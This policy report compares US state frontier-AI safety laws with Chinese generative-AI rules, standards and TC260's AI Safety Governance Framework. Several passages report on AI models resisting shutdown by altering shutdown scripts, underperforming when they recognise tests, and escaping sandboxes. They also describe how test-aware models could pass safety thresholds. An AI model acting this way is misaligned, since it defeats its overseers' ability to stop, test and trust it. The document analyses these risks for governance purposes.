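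The law lets the state fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, but it doesn't forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. The framework must also explain how the developer approaches national standards, so a company that commits in it to NIST's method is legally required to follow that method. Similarly, companies in China can be liable for falling short of a voluntary standard they have announced.

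Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit it. The Hugging Face break-in might therefore be a control incident under the federal guidance but not one that a company must report under California's law.

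The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. That is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, whereas the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of revenue.

### New York and Illinois

Before its final amendment, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage and covered developers that spent over $100 million on computing power, according to Mondaq. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise adopted much of the California text but kept several of New York's own provisions.

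Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it aligns some key definitions with California's, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Davis Polk adds that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and enforce parts of it.

Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Its main addition is a requirement for annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first in any state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

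| Law | Signed | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 1, 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025, amended March 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report incidents; annual independent audits from 2028 |

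The states passed these laws because Congress had not acted, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions an executive order by President Trump that aims to limit state AI laws. Trump has also spoken against "robust regulation". An executive order can't repeal a state law, but Congress could override one, and California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

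These state laws bind AI developers but do not set federal policy toward China. The US Constitution bars states from making treaties, and California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes the federal government's own lawful use of AI. American negotiators could use California's 50-person threshold in talks with Beijing, but no federal policy requires them to.

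## China's 2023 generative AI rules: grading promised, filing in practice

In July 2023 the CAC and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. The measures apply to companies that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. The regulators promised classification and grading in the measures but listed no grades. Instead, a service needs a security assessment and a filing only if it can shape public opinion or mobilize people.

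### Where Chinese grading came from

Chinese regulators graded computer systems long before they graded AI. A 1999 national standard divided these systems into protection levels, and in 2007 the Ministry of Public Security and three other agencies set up a national scheme with five levels. Under the *Management Rules for Multi-Level Protection of Information Security* (2007), translated by Stanford University's DigiChina project, organizations grade their own systems by who would suffer, and how badly, if the systems were destroyed.

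| Who or what would suffer | Harm | Grave harm | Especially grave harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens and organizations | Level 1 | Level 2 | Not listed |
| Social order and the public interest | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| National security | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |

These levels are risk tiers because duties come with them. From level 2 up, the operator must file with the local police within 30 days. At level 3, an outside body tests the system at least once a year, and the operator may use only security products whose core technology is Chinese-owned. At level 4, the tests take place every six months. Inside Privacy's *China Released Core National Standards Updating Mandatory Cybersecurity Requirements* notes that a 2018 draft update kept the five levels.

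The scheme grades a system only by how much damage its loss would do, so how well the system is defended doesn't affect its level. It also ranks the state above the individual, since grave harm to citizens puts a system at level 2, while any harm to national security puts it at level 3 or higher. A clinic whose lost records would gravely harm only its patients would be at level 2, so it would have to file with the police but would not need the yearly test.

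The Data Security Law of 2021 extended grading to data. Article 21 bases the grade on how important the data are to the economy and society, and on the danger if someone alters, leaks or steals them (DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The law names two upper grades, "important" data and "core" national data. DigiChina's *Online Data Security Management Regulations (Draft for Comment)* (2021) puts ordinary data below them. Companies that handle important data must assess the risks regularly and report the results to regulators, and mishandling core data can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). But the legislature let ministries and regional governments decide which data are important.

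Grading reached AI with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which also cover algorithms that generate content. Article 23, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), tells regulators to classify and grade providers by factors that include:

- the service's influence on public opinion or ability to mobilize people
- the type of content
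- the number of users
- the importance of the data it handles
- how far it interferes with what users do

The 2007 scheme grades a system by what happens when it breaks, while most of the factors in Article 23 concern what an algorithm does when it works as its owner intended. But Article 23 has no levels or weights, so nobody could use it to decide whether a shopping app with 300 million users ranks above a small political forum.

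Only the first factor directly triggers duties. A provider whose service can influence opinion or mobilize people must file details of its algorithm within 10 working days of launch and carry out a security assessment. Regulators must accept a complete filing within 30 working days. They can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000) for refusing to file.

A Chinese chatbot company can fall under all three schemes at once, with a protection level for its servers, grades for its data and a filing for its algorithm. Different authorities administer these rules.

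The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2023) suggested instead that the EU's draft AI Act may have inspired the graded approach in the 2023 Measures. The drafters could have read the European Commission's proposal, which was published in April 2021. But Chinese regulators already had domestic examples of grading in the Data Security Law, released in draft in 2020, and the much older five-level scheme. The European example may still have encouraged them to grade AI.

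### Three articles and no grades

Article 3 of the Measures, which was missing from the first draft of April 2023, contains the promise of grading. In Digital Watch's translation, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, it commits the state to "inclusive, prudent and classified and graded supervision" and, in the same sentence, to encouraging innovation. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, counts it among three pro-business provisions in the final version. Grading is partly a concession to industry, a sign that regulators won't treat every chatbot as equally dangerous.

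Under Article 16, the CAC and the ministries for fields such as education, industry and policing each supervise generative AI within their own areas, and national regulators are to write rules or guidelines for classifying and grading it. The article sets no deadline, number of levels or criteria for this grading. A draft standard with five grades did not come out until July 2026.

Article 17, which has more immediate effect, requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The April draft had applied this requirement to every generative AI service open to the public, so the narrower final wording was another concession.

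This gives Article 17 two levels. All providers covered by the Measures must follow the general rules, which, for example, forbid content that incites subversion and require steps against discrimination, and providers above the threshold must also assess and file. The Measures don't apply to companies that don't offer their tools to the public in mainland China, so a bank can build an assistant for its own staff without meeting any of these requirements.

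The filing threshold is vague. A 2018 regulation on security assessments covers services such as forums, chat groups and livestreams, and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilize people to do particular things. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time doesn't obviously fit, but providers of public chatbots generally file anyway.

### What a provider has to pass

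Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also runs a separate, tougher filing for generative AI services, which companies normally complete before launch. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice listing the latest filings, describes two routes, both of which start at the company's local internet office. The national CAC completes the filing if the company has its own model, while the local office registers products that only call an already filed model.

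This system sorts products by how companies build them, which has little to do with how dangerous they are. For example, if Article 17 covers both products, a medical advice app that runs on another company's filed model needs only local registration, while a poetry generator with its own model needs national filing.

Beijing's internet office has cut the average filing time to two months by giving companies individual guidance, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). That is still longer than the 30 working days, or about six weeks, that the 2022 rules allow for an algorithm filing.

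The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 describes what the security assessment should check. It lists 31 risks in five groups and, according to CSET's translation, requires companies to prepare more test material for some groups than for others.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Minimum test questions per risk | Minimum keywords per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content against "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism, or pornography | 8 | 50 | 200 |
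| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or age | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| Commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property | 5 | 20 | None |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy or reputation | 7 | 20 | None |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medicine and finance | 2 | 20 | None |

The assessment starts with the training data. Before collecting anything from a website or supplier, the company samples it. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", which mainly means it falls into one of the first four groups, the company cannot use that source. It samples again after collection and then filters everything. Assessors check at least 4,000 items by hand for each medium, such as text or images, and 96 percent must be clean. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and 98 percent of that must be clean.

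The company also builds a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it updates every month. Assessors put at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model and judge the answers by hand, then repeat the test using software to judge them. The model passes each check if at least 90 percent of its answers are acceptable.

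The pass mark covers all the risks together, so it shows little about any one of them. Suppose the bank holds 2,000 questions, 50 of them on promoting terrorism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. A model that failed every one would lose only about 2.5 percentage points, so it could still pass.

Severity doesn't affect the score either. An answer that promotes terrorism and a useless answer from a medical chatbot each count as one failure. The standard sorts risks by type (*fenlei*) but hardly grades them (*fenji*). It comes closest to grading where it requires services for critical infrastructure, medicine, finance and similar fields to have protection that suits their level of risk, but it doesn't define the levels.

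A separate test covers refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, including at least 20 on each risk in the first two groups, and at least 500 that it should answer. Assessors test the model on at least 300 questions from each set. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second. For a general chatbot, the second set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The chatbot's answers on these subjects must still avoid the 31 risks.

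After launch, the company must monitor what users type, suspend service to people who keep entering illegal content, employ enough monitoring staff, and repeat the assessment after important updates. Models that run on a phone or other device need a built-in keyword filter that updates when the device goes online.

The 90 percent threshold is in the main text of the standard, while the refusal thresholds and question bank sizes are in an appendix "for reference". A company that wants a filing number has little reason to argue that the appendix figures are optional.

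### How many services have filed

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed national filing, and local offices had registered another 955 applications and functions. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

| Period | New national filings | New local registrations |
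|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 446 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 520 |

Registrations have overtaken filings, so more new products now use an already filed model than introduce their own. The 133 filings in September and October included three services that run on phones and one for human-like interaction. Providers must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in the app or on its product page.

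The CAC counts only successful applications in its notices. Outsiders can't tell how hard the test is to pass without knowing how many applications companies withdrew or regulators rejected.

Many products also break the rules. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, reports that by July 2026 the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content. There were more than six times as many of these products as services and applications that had filed or registered by October, although some of the products may be much smaller than a typical filed service. A company probably worries more about losing its product this way than about a fine of a few thousand dollars.

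### Does China grade speech before physical harm?

Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that China classifies AI risk mainly by a system's capacity to shape political discourse, and much less by its potential harm to individual rights.

Under China's 2023 generative AI rules, a chatbot that discusses history with the public needs a filing, but AI that controls the valves in a chemical plant doesn't, although only the second could poison a town. Other Chinese laws cover the plant's industrial safety, but the main system for supervising generative AI doesn't cover the AI that controls its valves.

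The criticism fits the duties less well. The 2022 algorithm rules already protected delivery workers' pay and shielded shoppers from unfair personalized prices. Regulators dropped a ban on discriminatory user tags from the draft of those rules, but nine of the 31 risks in the 2025 standard concern discrimination. The test mostly covers what a model may say, and politics is only one part of that. It must include at least 400 questions on "socialist core values", 450 on discrimination and 280 on everything else.

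The 2025 standard barely covers physical danger. One of its 31 risks is endangering someone's physical or mental health, and none mentions CBRN weapons or loss of control. Instructions for making a nerve agent would presumably fail under the health item or as a danger to national security, but a company could meet every minimum without including a question about them. In the February 2024 technical document from which the standard was developed, TC260 asked providers to be careful with AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for misuse in making biological or chemical weapons. The standard has no such passage.

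China has arguably widened its concerns through other laws and rules. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2025) reports that the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 to add a clause on AI safety and development, in force since January 2026. Ministry rules need a basis in higher law, so the clause could support later rules even if it changes little now.

*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) traces the rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022 to the measures on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, that took effect in July 2026. A December 2025 draft of those measures required a person to take over the conversation if a user talked about committing suicide, a risk unrelated to public opinion.

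The reply is convincing about the range of risks Chinese regulators consider, but less convincing about who has to file. In its November 2026 notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China still applies the filing and registration procedure to services that can shape opinion or mobilize people. It counts the new human-like service in the same total as every other filing and gives it no grade. Chinese regulators have written about CBRN weapons and loss of control mainly in non-binding documents such as the AI Safety Governance Framework.

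## China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

The standards committee TC260 has published a new version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each version lists the dangers of AI, suggests countermeasures and includes advice for people who build and use AI. None of it is legally binding, including the parts on weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control.

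### Who wrote it and what force it has

TC260 released version 2.0 with CNCERT-CC, China's computer emergency response center. Its acknowledgments include Alibaba, Huawei, and leading research labs and universities, according to Sheehan and Singer. The contributors to version 3.0 included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC data and technology center, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, 新华网.

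State media sometimes attribute the framework to the Chinese government in their English coverage. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) does so for version 3.0, and Lin's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) does so for version 2.0. This attribution is true only to the extent that the CAC guided the work.

杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) carries a state television interview about version 3.0 of the framework with Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law. Wen compared the framework to a ruler that regulators can measure companies with, and said that companies that follow it may win their customers' trust.

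The framework also leads to documents with more force. According to Sheehan and Singer, TC260 released a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 four months after publishing it, and invited organizations to help write a formal standard on grading ten days after version 2.0. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) reports that Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that industry associations can also bring users and security companies together to write group standards, and even industry or national ones.

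### Three families of risk

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists 13 inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, and 13 application risks, which come from how people use it. Inherent risks include biased algorithms, poisoned training data and back doors in software tools. Application risks include deepfakes that fool face recognition, help with crime, and "cognitive warfare", which means using AI to spread propaganda or interfere in another country's affairs.

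Version 2.0 added derivative risks, which are AI's wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. Suppose a company lets an AI system pay its bills. If the model invents an invoice, that is an inherent risk. If the company gives the system access to every account and it empties the wrong one, that is an application risk. If thousands of companies use AI to pay their bills and bookkeepers can no longer find work, that is a derivative risk.

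TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) keeps the three families of risk. Headings in the English translation call the third family "secondary" in one place and "derivative" in another, so searching for only one term can miss part of it. The inherent family has grown to 17 risks. One addition is synthetic training data, which is generated by AI and can make later models less accurate.

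The application family changed more. It now opens with agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and embodied AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot or a car. An agent might misuse a stolen password, misunderstand its instructions, use a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or act on false memories that someone planted. With robots, TC260 worries about injuries, emotional dependence, and failures that spread from one machine to a whole warehouse or fleet. Wen said the change was made because models had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks since late 2025, so agents' online actions now have physical effects.

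The risk families overlap. TC260 classifies an agent's poor reasoning as an application risk, although it may come from a flaw in the underlying model, which would make it an inherent risk. Individual entries are therefore a better basis for comparing versions than the families they are in.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2024 | September 2025 | September 2026 |
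| Families of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, derivative | Inherent, application, derivative |
| Loss of control | A possible future ethical risk | Principles of human control; emergency stops | Also a present fault in some models |
| Open-weight models | Flaws spread when developers reuse a model | Flaws spread; criminals can train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards; developers can't fix every copy |

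The framework lists risks without ranking them. Version 1.0 has one entry for hallucination and one for an AI takeover. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in version 2.0 and asked how the Communist Party prioritizes them. China's binding rules suggest that political content comes first.

### Loss of control, from the future to the present

Version 1.0 lists loss of control last among three "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. TC260 wrote that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The countermeasures for ethical risks hardly address this. TC260 recommended that developers filter their training data to prevent discrimination, and that AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive areas have emergency controls. These measures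 might not cover a laboratory model that began to copy itself.

Version 2.0 is more practical than the first version. An appendix lists principles for trustworthy AI, and Sheehan and Singer report that human control comes first. Under this principle, developers should build in human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. The circuit breakers and "one-click control" are for emergencies. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important updates in version 2.0.

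In 3.0, TC260 also lists misbehavior by existing models, and places it among the inherent risks, a few lines below hallucination. A text box, which cites unnamed industry reports, describes models that have:

- refused to stop when a user shut them down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script
- recognized that they were in a test, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done
- broken out of an isolated test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score

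The last item closely matches what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026, though TC260 names no company or model.

The framework's explanation of the danger has also changed. Version 1.0 describes an AI that becomes self-aware and wants power, while version 3.0 describes models that break rules to finish a task or improve a test result, without needing ambitions of their own. The newer explanation is easier to investigate because an engineer can check whether a model edited a shutdown script but can't easily check whether it is self-aware. It also gives developers a specific problem to fix now.

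But some of the behavior described in 3.0 would defeat the countermeasures in 2.0. A one-click stop is little use against a model that has disabled it. Tests are also less useful if a model can recognize them. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 20 percent of real questions, but recognizes nine out of ten test questions and answers those acceptably. It would fail only 2 percent of the test and clear the 90 percent pass mark for Chinese generative AI services, although its real rate of acceptable answers is only 80 percent.

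TC260 acknowledges that such behavior makes AI harder to control and interrupt and casts doubt on safety tests. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described the official approach to state television, 央广网 reports. Companies test their own systems, outside organizations verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. The tests change as the technology does. Extra layers of checking should catch a company that cheats, but they help less against a model that behaves well when it notices it is being tested.

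Loss of control also appears in the other two families. Agents that launch cyberattacks by themselves are an application risk, and AI that escapes human control altogether is a derivative risk. In the preface, TC260 says that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development may exceed people's ability to predict and control it. On the day 3.0 came out, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from researchers at the American developer Anthropic had drawn attention in China, where policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks.

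### Weapons

The weapons entry in 1.0 covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. Unlike the American term CBRN, it includes missiles and leaves out radiological weapons, such as a bomb that scatters radioactive material. TC260 feared that AI would greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, obtain and use these weapons. Its countermeasures were to exclude sensitive data about the weapons from training and to trace the end use of AI systems.

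Sheehan and Singer count weapons among the subjects that 2.0 treats in more depth. The instruction to exclude sensitive weapons data from training was already in 1.0 in nearly the same words. The main addition seems to be a warning that extremists could obtain weapons knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents and uses them in its answer.

Retrieval makes the countermeasure less effective. Even if a developer removed every paper on nerve agents from the training data, the model could still find one in a database and explain it. Removing the data is also difficult, because much of the chemistry behind nerve agents is shared with pesticides and medicines. A developer would need to control what the model retrieves and what it answers, as well as its training data.

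Chinese officials were still concerned about biological risks in 2026. Four days before version 3.0 of the framework came out, the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and risks at the intersection of AI and biology.

### Cyberattacks

In version 1.0, TC260 treated cyberattacks as something people do with AI, which they might use to find weaknesses in software, crack passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails. It listed AI-designed cyber weapons separately, in the same entry as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

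Version 3.0 has a separate section on cyberattacks, which lists three risks. One is that attack skills spread, because an attacker can now launch a complex attack by giving instructions in ordinary language. Another is that defenses fall behind, because security software that relies on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may fail against AI that keeps changing its methods. The third is that AI's uneven development may upset the balance of capabilities in cyberspace, though TC260 does not say between whom.

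The remaining risk involves no human attacker. An agent given a legitimate task may attack another system to complete the task, and in serious cases this could cause a large incident without warning. TC260 also notes that advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly carried out multi-step simulated attacks, broken out of their test environments and connected to outside networks.

These risks call for different responses. A company can ban a user who asks for malicious code. If its own agent attacks another system during ordinary work, there may be no user to ban, so the company has to limit what the agent can access. An agreement between two governments to stop criminals from misusing AI would do little to prevent this kind of attack.

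### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Version 1.0 has no entry specifically for open-weight models, only a warning that flaws in a foundation model carry over to the products built on it, which can also happen with closed models.

Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It warned that flaws could spread from an open model to everything built on it, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its only countermeasure was to assess the spread of flaws more thoroughly, which might find a flaw but wouldn't stop a criminal who already has a copy of the model. Sheehan and Singer found this countermeasure unsatisfying.

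In version 3.0 of the framework, TC260 criticizes both open and closed models. Users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and the developer can't repair every copy. If a company learns that its closed chatbot explains how to make a toxin, it can fix the model for everyone on its own servers, but with an open model it can only publish a better version and hope that people switch. TC260 objects to closed models because one company alone designs the safeguards, using rules that outsiders can't properly inspect and users can't adjust.

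This comparison suits Chinese companies, which have promoted open-weight models partly because security teams can inspect and modify them, as The Straits Times notes. Both criticisms are sound, though an American company with closed models might dismiss the comparison as a competitor's sales pitch. The criticism of open models applies to some of China's best-known developers.

The advice on open models has also become stricter. In a fuller version of the television interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says that 3.0 sets "red lines" for what people must not do when downloading and using open-source models. Wen argues that this need not hold back innovation, because safety requirements can rise and fall with the risk. Since the framework is not law, crossing one of these lines is illegal only if a law or regulation also forbids it.

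### Export controls as a safety risk

The framework has listed other countries' export controls as a supply chain risk since version 1.0. TC260 wrote that "certain countries" may use technology barriers and export restrictions to "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain", cutting off chips, software and tools. Version 3.0 keeps much the same wording but adds services to the things a country might lose, which could include foreign cloud computing or access to foreign models.

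TC260 names no country, but the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, citing national security. The Chinese list of risks therefore includes a policy that American officials present as a safeguard. This is less strange in Chinese than in English, because *anquan* means both safety and security, and normally includes a secure supply of chips.

In its countermeasures, 1.0 advises developers to consider supply chain security when they choose chips, software and data, and to repair flaws quickly. It does not call for negotiation over the controls. TC260 also does not object to export controls in general. Elsewhere, 1.0 tells Chinese developers to comply with export control requirements when they provide models and algorithms abroad.

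This entry can mislead anyone counting the risks the two countries share. NIST's value-chain category most closely matches a separate Chinese entry on faulty components, so a careful comparison would pair those two and record export controls as a disagreement.

### The proposal to register powerful systems

TC260 also proposed in version 1.0 of the framework that China register AI systems used in certain industries and those whose computing power and reasoning ability pass "a certain threshold". These systems would need safeguards at every stage from design to maintenance. TC260 didn't say where the threshold should be, how to measure reasoning ability or what would happen to a company that failed to register.

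The 2024 registration proposal resembles the EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models more than China's own filing procedure. A company that trained a very powerful model and used it only for its own research would not have to file in China today, but it might have had to register under the proposal. The filing procedure leaves a large gap for catastrophic risk, since a model can escape control or help an employee make a weapon before its public release.

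Version 3.0 of TC260's framework still considers capability, grading a system's risk by its level of intelligence, the setting in which it is used and the scale of use. But no one has to report a powerful model to a regulator because of its grade. If Chinese and American officials wanted to exchange information about their most capable models, the Chinese officials could not rely on their filing records to identify all of China's.

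### A call for guidelines on catastrophic risk

In the general principles of Framework 3.0, TC260 calls for active research into consensus guidelines for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The matching paragraph in 1.0 lacks this call but includes a commitment to safeguard national sovereignty, security and development interests, which the 3.0 paragraph omits.

Other principles have changed in the same direction. In 1.0, TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 3.0, it had added risks to human survival and development. Version 3.0 also has a fifth principle, absent from 1.0, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. Under this principle, China should build international consensus and set up laws, monitoring, warnings and emergency responses so that AI always stays under human control.

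The call for guidelines is weak as a diplomatic offer because it proposes studying them but not yet adopting any. TC260 sets no deadline and doesn't define catastrophic risk in that passage, so a foreign government couldn't tell whether the guidelines would cover an attack that injured 51 people, as California's law does, or only threats to all of humanity. The principle on international cooperation names one forum, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. American officials might prefer to discuss the subject elsewhere.

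Still, foreign negotiators can quote the call. For example, an American official proposing joint work on catastrophic risk could point out that a Chinese committee under the CAC's guidance had already asked for it.

### Whom the framework is for

Sheehan and Singer asked whether Framework 2.0 was written mainly for foreign or domestic readers. If it was diplomacy, China might have included loss of control and weapons to appeal to foreign readers. If it was written for Chinese officials and companies, it is better evidence of what Chinese experts believe and what rules may follow.

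Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 of the framework was aimed mostly at a domestic audience. TC260 released it during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event. When the UN General Assembly met a week later, China used the meeting to present a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. Version 1.0 had also led quickly to work on Chinese standards. Sheehan and Singer thought that version 2.0 let China lead by example abroad but did not prepare for any particular international agreement.

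There is also evidence that the framework is meant to support international cooperation. TC260 began 1.0 by saying that the framework would carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a 2023 diplomatic proposal, and promote consensus among governments and international organizations. Every version has an official English translation, which takes up more than half the pages of 3.0. On releasing 2.0, the CAC said it would help advance cooperation under multilateral mechanisms, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. An expert quoted in China Daily said that the measures showed China's willingness to cooperate and brought it closer to international norms.

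The two purposes have been hard to separate from the start. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) connects version 1.0 of the framework with domestic plans for a system to supervise AI safety, but notes that China first raised the idea in the Global AI Governance Initiative.

Sheehan and Singer's evidence is stronger for version 2.0 because it concerns what TC260 did with the framework. Statements about global cooperation take little effort to write, and Chinese officials attach them to many documents. Writing standards takes companies and regulators months, and they would have little reason to do that work for show.

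The answer is less clear for 3.0. TC260 again released it at Cybersecurity Week, this time in Jinan, and Chinese officials discussed its subject frankly at home. According to 央广网, Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC center that helped write it, told state television that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. He probably would not have volunteered that if he only wanted to impress foreigners.

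The call for consensus guidelines supports the other reading, since Chinese companies can't carry it out by themselves. Some foreign observers also read 3.0 as a diplomatic signal. Nine days after its release, AI Safety in China discussed it as a clue to China's thinking before Xi Jinping met Donald Trump. The timing is weak evidence, however, since TC260 also released the two earlier versions in September. The entry on export controls fits either reading, because it is both a protest to Washington and a reason for Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

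## How China's draft standard sets a grade

In July 2026, three years after Chinese regulators promised to grade generative AI, TC260 published a draft national standard for grading AI applications. Under the draft, developers and operators identify what kind of application they have, assess its risks and place it at one of five levels. The levels don't yet impose legal duties.

### Three factors and five levels

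The five levels first appeared in September 2025, in an appendix to version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework. Version 1.0 had introduced only the concept of grading AI systems, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The appendix bases the grade on three factors: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of use.

A translation model can show how each factor matters. If it mistranslates a menu, a tourist might order the wrong dish, but a mistake when a surgeon uses it to ask about allergies could kill a patient. If the model also orders drugs based on its own translation, a mistake can do harm before anyone notices. A fault in an app that 10,000 clinics use will hurt more people than the same fault in one clinic.

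| Level | Name in Framework 2.0 (SESEC's translation) | Name in the July 2026 draft (China Briefing's translation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Low |
| 2 | Moderate | General |
| 3 | Considerable | Relatively serious |
| 4 | Major | Major |
| 5 | Extremely serious | Extraordinarily major |

The two columns probably translate the same Chinese words. China Briefing names the draft's levels but doesn't define them, and the names alone don't show how much harm separates "major" from "relatively serious". A 2007 State Council regulation on workplace accidents uses the top four names and attaches figures to them. An accident is "general" if it kills fewer than three people, "relatively serious" from three deaths, "major" from ten and "extraordinarily major" from 30. The regulation also has thresholds for serious injuries and economic losses. AI assessors could borrow such figures to judge severity,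 but not probability, because the regulation grades accidents that have already happened.

Sheehan and Singer found the grading system in version 2.0 rather abstract and a bit bureaucratic. It was meant for each sector's regulators to adapt. TC260 kept the grading principles as the first appendix of version 3.0, and the main text calls for countermeasures that match the grade. Grading is still a smaller part of the framework than classification. The official notice on Xinhuanet describes the framework's approach as risk classification, technical responses and comprehensive governance.

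### From application to grade

The July 2026 draft turns the appendix into a procedure. According to China Briefing, assessors first classify the application by its scenario, such as finance or healthcare; its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously; and its intelligence, meaning how capable and autonomous it is.

The draft standard replaces the framework's scale criterion with task. Scale can still affect the grade, because an application with more users can harm more people and so cause more severe damage.

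Assessors then look for risks in five domains: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. An appendix lists the risks in each. Assessors judge how likely each harm is and how severe it would be, and the highest result sets the level of the whole application. They must repeat the assessment as the application changes.

China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* both give September 13, 2027 as the deadline for comments, but the year seems to be a mistake for 2026. September 13, 2026 was exactly 60 days after the draft's release on July 15, a normal consultation period for a Chinese national standard. If so, the consultation has already closed. China Briefing accepts the 2027 date and takes the unusually long consultation as a sign that TC260 expects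 a lot of input from industry.

The national standard for generative AI services took effect 18 months after its draft. At the same pace, the grading standard would take effect around January 2028.

### A hospital triage agent

An AI agent at a hospital might read patients' messages, rank them by urgency, answer the least urgent ones itself and book appointments for the rest. Its scenario is healthcare. Its task is decision support when it ranks messages for a nurse, and closer to autonomous control when it replies without a nurse.

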